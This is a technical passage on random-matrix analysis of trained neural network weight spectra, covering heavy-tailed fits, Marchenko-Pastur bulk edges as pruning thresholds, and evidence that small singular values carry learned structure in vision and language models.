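Hodgkinson and colleagues generalise the Marchenko-Pastur law to fit these spectra. The eigenvalues of an unstructured random matrix repel each other, which keeps them evenly spread and gives the bulk a sharp edge. Their model weakens this repulsion through a parameter κ. As κ tends to infinity, the model gives the Marchenko-Pastur law, and smaller values give heavier tails. The three heaviest spectra in the experiment correspond to κ = 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001. The distribution has no upper bulk edge for any finite κ.

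These tails come from correlations between the trained weights rather than from heavy-tailed individual weights, which could violate the fourth-moment condition. A finite fourth moment for the trained entries would therefore not restore the bound. The model attributes the shape of the tail to structure in the singular vectors. A good fit is weak evidence for that mechanism, because the model has an extra parameter and needs a separate covariance matrix to produce spikes. Hodgkinson and colleagues consider it premature to link κ precisely to how well a network generalises.

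A follow-up paper, *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026), tries to establish this link for the last layer. It scores a model by the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of the eigenvalues of WᵀW. The score needs no data, and it tracked test accuracy closely in image classifiers and in the Pythia and Qwen3.5 language models. Heavier tails were not always better, since language models improved as κ rose later in training. The derivation assumes that the network fits its training labels exactly, which large language models do not do.

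### The bulk edge as a noise threshold

If a trained matrix were the sum of random noise and a low-rank signal, singular values above the bulk edge would come from the signal, and an engineer could compress the network by deleting the rest. This would also delete any learned direction with θ below 1, since by the outlier theorem such a direction produces no singular value above the edge.

In practice, the first difficulty is estimating the noise variance, which sets the edge. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, compared two methods on small networks. One matches the eigenvalues in the bulk to the Marchenko-Pastur law, and the other smooths the observed spectrum and fits the law to the result. They also raised the threshold to allow for Tracy-Widom fluctuations, by about 0.1% for a square matrix of width 1,024.

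The two methods sometimes gave different numbers of outliers. In the first layer of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, they gave 226 and 260 outliers among 1,024 singular values. The choice of method had little practical effect. A LeNet image classifier reached 76.3% accuracy with either one after all singular values below the threshold were deleted from every layer. However, the signal in these layers was not always low-rank, since up to 28% of the singular values were above the threshold.

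Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, tested the edge on a much larger model, the ViT-B/16 image transformer. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 85.1% before pruning. After they removed half the weights and briefly retrained the model, its accuracy was 81.7% if they had removed the smallest weights and 82.6% if they had used the edge directly. With 70% removed, the figures were 67.4% and 71.5%.

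A third method did better, with 83.3% and 77.9%. It uses the Marchenko-Pastur fit only to decide how much to prune in each layer, prunes too much, and then restores the most useful weights. Part of its advantage may come from the restoration step rather than the edge. In one layer, the fitted bulk contained 99.7% of the spectrum, while in another layer of the same network it contained 73% and the fit was poor. Berlyand and colleagues describe the split into noise and signal as a modelling device and do not claim that every direction below the edge is noise.

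*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) examined the weight matrices of attention layers, which pass information between tokens, in 11 transformer language models. Deleting every singular value above the threshold in Mistral-7B reduced its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 62.7% to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In LLaMA-2-7B, deleting an equal number of singular values from below its threshold reduced accuracy from 45.8% to 32.9%.

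This comparison shows that large singular values matter more than small ones, but it doesn't show that the bulk edge separates the important ones from the rest. It uses two different models, and the deleted outliers held most of the squared Frobenius norm in three of the four kinds of matrix in Mistral-7B. The threshold may also be too low. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise variance from the median squared singular value, which they divide by 2 for a square matrix. In a purely random square matrix, the median squared normalised singular value is about 0.65, so the estimated variance is 0.33 instead of 1. With the usual formula for the edge, the threshold would be 1.14 instead of 2, and about 31% of the singular values of pure noise would count as outliers. In the query matrices of LLaMA-2-7B, 37% of the singular values were above the threshold.

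Dewage and colleagues deleted about 219 below-threshold singular values from each layer's value matrix in LLaMA-3-8B, and MMLU accuracy fell from 66.0% to 25.4%, so not everything below the threshold is noise. They accept that the bulk contains learned structure and treat the threshold as a diagnostic approximation.

### Where a random-looking bulk comes from

Weight decay alone can remove most of the initial weights during training, so a bulk that follows the Marchenko-Pastur law afterward is not necessarily left over from initialization. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the existing weights by 0.99997, so after 100,000 steps only 5% of the initial matrix is left. Any bulk larger than this remnant must come mainly from the updates. Berlyand and colleagues prove that in a simplified model with a penalty on the squared weights, the random part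 vanishes in the limit of long training while the spikes persist.

Gradient noise alone can produce random-matrix statistics. Each update averages the gradients of a randomly chosen batch, so it contains a random error. Aarts and colleagues show that this noise makes the eigenvalues of WᵀW repel each other, with a strength that depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. They trained 7,500 restricted Boltzmann machines at each setting. The spacings between neighbouring eigenvalues with equal target values followed the random-matrix law that Thamm and colleagues used to test for randomness, and the average spacing grew as the square root of that ratio.

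The spacing test therefore cannot distinguish initial noise from noise that training has added. These machines had only ten visible and ten hidden units, so extending the explanation to the bulk of a large transformer is an inference.

The bulk might also contain information that looks random. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to copy another network with random weights. A perfect copy has learned every weight, but its spectrum still follows the Marchenko-Pastur law. They argue that image classification is different because the rule a network learns from images fits into a low-rank matrix, but they accept that matching the law does not prove that the network learned nothing.

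Even weights that are still initial noise can be essential to a network's accuracy. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one with its first two layers frozen at their random initial values. The fully trained network reached 53.5% accuracy and the frozen one 46%. They then deleted singular values from the first two layers of each network until their sum had fallen by 80%. The fully trained network kept 50% accuracy, but the frozen one fell to random guessing because its later layers had learned to use the particular random features that the frozen layers produced.

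Learned structure also appeared at the lower edge of the bulk. In BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B, query matrices had large outliers, while attention-output matrices stayed closer to the Marchenko-Pastur law. Some rectangular matrices also had singular values below the lower edge. Like the singular vectors of the large outliers, those of these small values often aligned with the main directions of variation in the layer's inputs. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values from Pythia's feed-forward matrices harmed its predictions more than deleting a tenth from the middle of the spectrum.

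Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a question-answering task. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values of its weight matrices before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but deleting them afterwards reduced it sharply. They suggest that compressing a language model could undo its alignment training in the same way, though they tested only BoolQ.
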